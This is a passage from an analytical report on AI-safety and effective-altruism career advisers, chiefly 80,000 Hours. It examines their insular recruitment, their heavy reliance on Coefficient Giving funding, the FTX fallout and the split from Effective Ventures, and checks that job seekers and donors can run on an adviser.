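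Her argument applies to 80,000 Hours, which looks for impartial altruists and is more likely to accept applicants who already know its material. Shared values help a small team work together, and 80,000 Hours also looks for people who want to see the world as it is, even when that means changing their minds. But someone who already accepts an adviser's premises is less likely to question them. Advisers could reserve a few calls each month for strong applicants who reject their ranking of problems, and record what they learn from those calls.

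Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, writing in the journal First Monday in 2024, described career advising, web forums, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions as ways the AI safety community both recruits members and produces knowledge. They claimed that members then take its ideas into technology companies, universities and policy organisations. Career advisers can reinforce this process. 80,000 Hours, for example, sends people into organisations working on AI and relies on experts from the same circles when it ranks the world's problems. If those experts share a mistake, new recruits may not correct it.

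A more recent complaint is that the field has too little public support. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office that drew at most a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. It argues that AI safety groups spent years talking privately to researchers, executives and policymakers, and left public debate to industry lobbyists and populists. It suggests that worries about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance could lead more people to take the larger risks seriously.

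Early advocates chose the private approach because they feared that publicity might start a race, and Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller on superintelligence did help to inspire the founding of OpenAI. But some people inside the field share the criticism. When asked about the community's mistakes in a survey two years earlier, 17 prominent AI safety experts complained mainly of excessive theory and insularity.

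One protest is a poor sample of the field. An adviser that fills research posts doesn't need a mass movement, but its recommendations now include campaigning, state politics and public communication. Someone who has organised a trade union or run a local newspaper may be better at this work than another philosophy graduate, and an adviser that looks mainly for people who think like its staff could miss such people.

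The strongest evidence that the usual network misses good people comes from the funder Coefficient Giving. *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) describes the funder's first open call for organisations that help people into high-impact careers. Staff had estimated a 25% chance of getting more than 40 applications, and they got 474. They gave about $13.1 million to 28 groups, and found that many of the strongest proposals came from well outside effective altruism, some from organisations they hadn't known about. Most of the groups they name focus on causes other than AI safety, so the result doesn't show that AI safety has overlooked as much.

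Advisers have widened their reach more than their selection criteria. In July 2025, 80,000 Hours released a 34-minute video about the *AI 2027* scenario, which got 5.1 million views within weeks, and it planned to reach more Chinese students in English-speaking countries. In its 2019 review, after outside advisers worried that some of its effects on the movement's culture were bad, it acknowledged that it had paid too little attention to those effects and gave culture somewhat more weight when choosing projects. A much larger audience should produce more varied applicants, but the people who get calls will change less if staff keep using the same standards.

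### How much money comes from one funder

80,000 Hours had received about £45 million in donations by January 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Our donors* lists Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as its largest donor at "over £20 million", or at least 44% of the total. The 13 grants to 80,000 Hours that Open Philanthropy listed before it changed its name give a better estimate. They add up to $39.4 million, including $10.6 million for marketing.

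| Period | From Coefficient Giving | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All donations to January 2026, from the donor page | Over £20M | About £45M | At least 44% |
| All donations to May 2024, using the grant list | $30.1M, or about £24M | About £30.9M | About three-quarters |
| Fundraising target for the year to mid-2025, without marketing | About $6.8M | About $8.5M | 80% |

The second row assumes that a pound was worth $1.25 and that Coefficient Giving had paid every listed grant by May 2024. The row's total comes from an older version of the donor page, where 80,000 Hours used the same open-ended bracket.

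80,000 Hours wants a larger share of its money to come from donors other than Coefficient Giving. When it published its appeal for the year to mid-2025, it had raised $200,000 of the $1.7 million it needed from those donors. It aimed to keep a year of basic costs in reserve, so that it would have time to shrink or find new donors if Coefficient Giving withdrew.

Probably Good has also relied on Open Philanthropy. *Probably Good — General Support* (Open Philanthropy, 2022) records a first grant of $300,000. Open Philanthropy gave $455,800 for online guides a year later and another $250,000 for guides in May 2024 (Open Philanthropy, 2024). Later in 2024 it awarded $2 million over two years, which paid for the expansion (Open Philanthropy, 2024). The four grants total about $3 million.

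High Impact Professionals received $251,110 from Open Philanthropy for 2025, a large sum for a small organisation. Grant records don't include recipients' total income, so they don't show what share of it comes from Open Philanthropy. AI Safety Quest runs on volunteers and small donations, so it depends less on any one funder but can do much less.

Different teams at Coefficient Giving make these grants. The global catastrophic risks team funds 80,000 Hours, and the effective giving and careers programme funds High Impact Professionals, so both broad and specialist advisers can get support there. But Coefficient Giving's main funders are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and a change in their priorities could affect all the advisers at once.

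### How the money could bend advice

Open Philanthropy also funds many of the places where advisers send people. In 2025 it gave $1.6 million to the London Initiative for Safe AI, for example, and it funds AI fellowships. When an adviser recommends a funded institute to someone and it hires them, the adviser, the institute and the funder can all report a success, even if nobody independent has checked whether the institute does useful work.

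A funder can influence an adviser without giving orders. Staff may hesitate to criticise an institute that their main donor likes, or treat the donor's support as proof of the institute's quality. They may also prioritise whatever the donor measures. Coefficient Giving judged its 2026 grants to career-advising programmes linked to effective altruism partly by how many career moves the programmes could produce for their budget. An adviser can improve that figure by counting generously, or by helping people who were about to move anyway. Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger* (2026) leaves open how far the funder should "shape this ecosystem versus respond to it".

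80,000 Hours has taken advice from people connected to its funding, which gives some grounds for concern. When Wiblin prepared the 2017 profile that ranked AI highly, he consulted Jaan Tallinn, who knew the subject well but was also a donor. Tallinn has given 80,000 Hours between £100,000 and £400,000, some of it before 2017. Rodriguez's 2026 advice on what work to choose came from Zabel, an employee of the largest funder.

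There is also evidence that 80,000 Hours reaches its own conclusions. It made AI a priority in 2016, a year before the first support from Coefficient Giving listed on its donor page. That timing isn't conclusive, because Coefficient Giving announced its own interest in AI in 2016 and a charity can guess what a future donor would like. In 2025, 80,000 Hours published the disappointing result of its paid marketing, although Coefficient Giving had funded marketing for years. Funding has also brought scrutiny, such as Cotra's check of the top plan changes.

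80,000 Hours discloses its connection to Coefficient Giving in several places, including Rodriguez's appeal and a disclaimer on the grant-maker's own job board entry. A similar note on every employer that Coefficient Giving supports would help job seekers more, because they are less likely to know about those connections.

Disclosure tells people where to look for bias but doesn't show whether there is any. The following findings would suggest that money had bent the advice:

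- 80,000 Hours' staff rate vacancies at funded employers higher than independent reviewers do when the reviewers can't see the employer's name;
- an adviser changes its ranking of problems soon after its funder does, without citing new evidence;
- former staff report criticisms of a funded organisation that they felt unable to make publicly;
- advisers discourage clients from joining weak organisations, but rarely when their own funder supports them.

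An outside researcher could run the first test on a few hundred vacancies in a week or two, since 80,000 Hours already scores each one. The reviewers would need to know the field but not depend on the same grants, and finding them would probably take longer than rating the vacancies.

### FTX and the break with Effective Ventures

Sam Bankman-Fried gave 80,000 Hours between £100,000 and £400,000 before 2017, and his trading firm, Alameda Research, gave between £50,000 and £100,000 in 2018 and 2019. Together these gifts make up at most about 1% of all donations to 80,000 Hours, but it later presented him to readers as a model. He was an obvious example of earning to give, so this doesn't show that his donations bought the coverage, but an adviser should disclose a donation alongside any such story.

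The collapse did more damage through Effective Ventures, the parent charity. One of its trustees was chief executive of the FTX Foundation and another was an unpaid adviser to the FTX Future Fund, according to Protos' *Probe finds Effective Ventures charity acted ‘diligently’ after FTX collapse*. Effective Ventures reported the bankruptcy to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. The commission opened an inquiry in December 2022, partly because of those two trustees. It found no evidence of improper conduct by them, according to Civil Society's *Regulator ends investigation into charity backed by failed crypto platform* (2024). Amy Spiller, the commission's head of investigations, was satisfied that the trustees had acted quickly to protect the charity's assets and resolve conflicts of interest.

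Effective Ventures repaid the money it had received from FTX. The forum user habryka noticed that the regulator gave the repayment as $4.2 million, while Effective Ventures had announced $26.8 million. The larger figure includes the repayment by the American organisation of the same name. According to Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform’s estate* (2024), the British charity said its own payment equalled everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022.

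The crisis led Howie Lempel, the chief executive of 80,000 Hours, to leave and run the British charity temporarily. In October 2023 he decided not to return. Brenton Mayer was interim chief executive until Niel Bowerman took over in January 2024. 80,000 Hours says the long uncertainty made ambitious planning harder.

After settling with the FTX estate, Effective Ventures announced that its projects would become independent. 80,000 Hours had already decided in December 2023 to leave, and completed the move on 1 April 2025. It now consists of two British organisations. 80,000 Hours Limited runs the services, and the 80,000 Hours Foundation, a registered charity, handles donations and owns the intellectual property. The foundation's board members are Katie Hearsum, who chairs it, Susan Shi and Anna Weldon, who also sits on the board of 80,000 Hours Limited.

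The separation makes it less likely that a lawsuit or scandal at another project will use up 80,000 Hours' money or take away its leaders. It does little to reduce the organisation's dependence on Coefficient Giving, which is still its largest donor. The new boards could help reduce that dependence if they include people who have no ties to Coefficient Giving or its grantees and are willing to question the chief executive about them.

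### Checks before relying on an adviser

The pharmacist can do most of the following checks in an evening, before she changes her plans on an adviser's recommendation:

- Look up who funds the adviser and who funds the employer. If the same grant-maker pays for both, she should ask a former employee, or a biosecurity expert outside the movement, what the employer has achieved.
- Ask the adviser to name an organisation with the same funder that they would advise her not to join, and why. An adviser who can't think of one may not be judging these organisations closely.
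- Ask how many people with ten years in health care the adviser has helped, and where they work now. If there are none, a service for experienced professionals may know more about her options.
- Tell the adviser which part of its ranking she disagrees with. A good adviser will discuss the disagreement and still help her.
- If the adviser turns her down, apply to another.

A donor has more leverage and can ask for documents. Income by source for the past three years and the number of months of reserves will show how much losing one funder would hurt the adviser. A list of trustees' other posts will show whether any of them also works for a funder or a recommended employer, and the minutes should record that those trustees left the room when the board discussed that organization. The donor can also ask what happened to a sample of rejected applicants. If the adviser has never checked, a small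 grant to find out may be more useful than spending the same amount on more calls.
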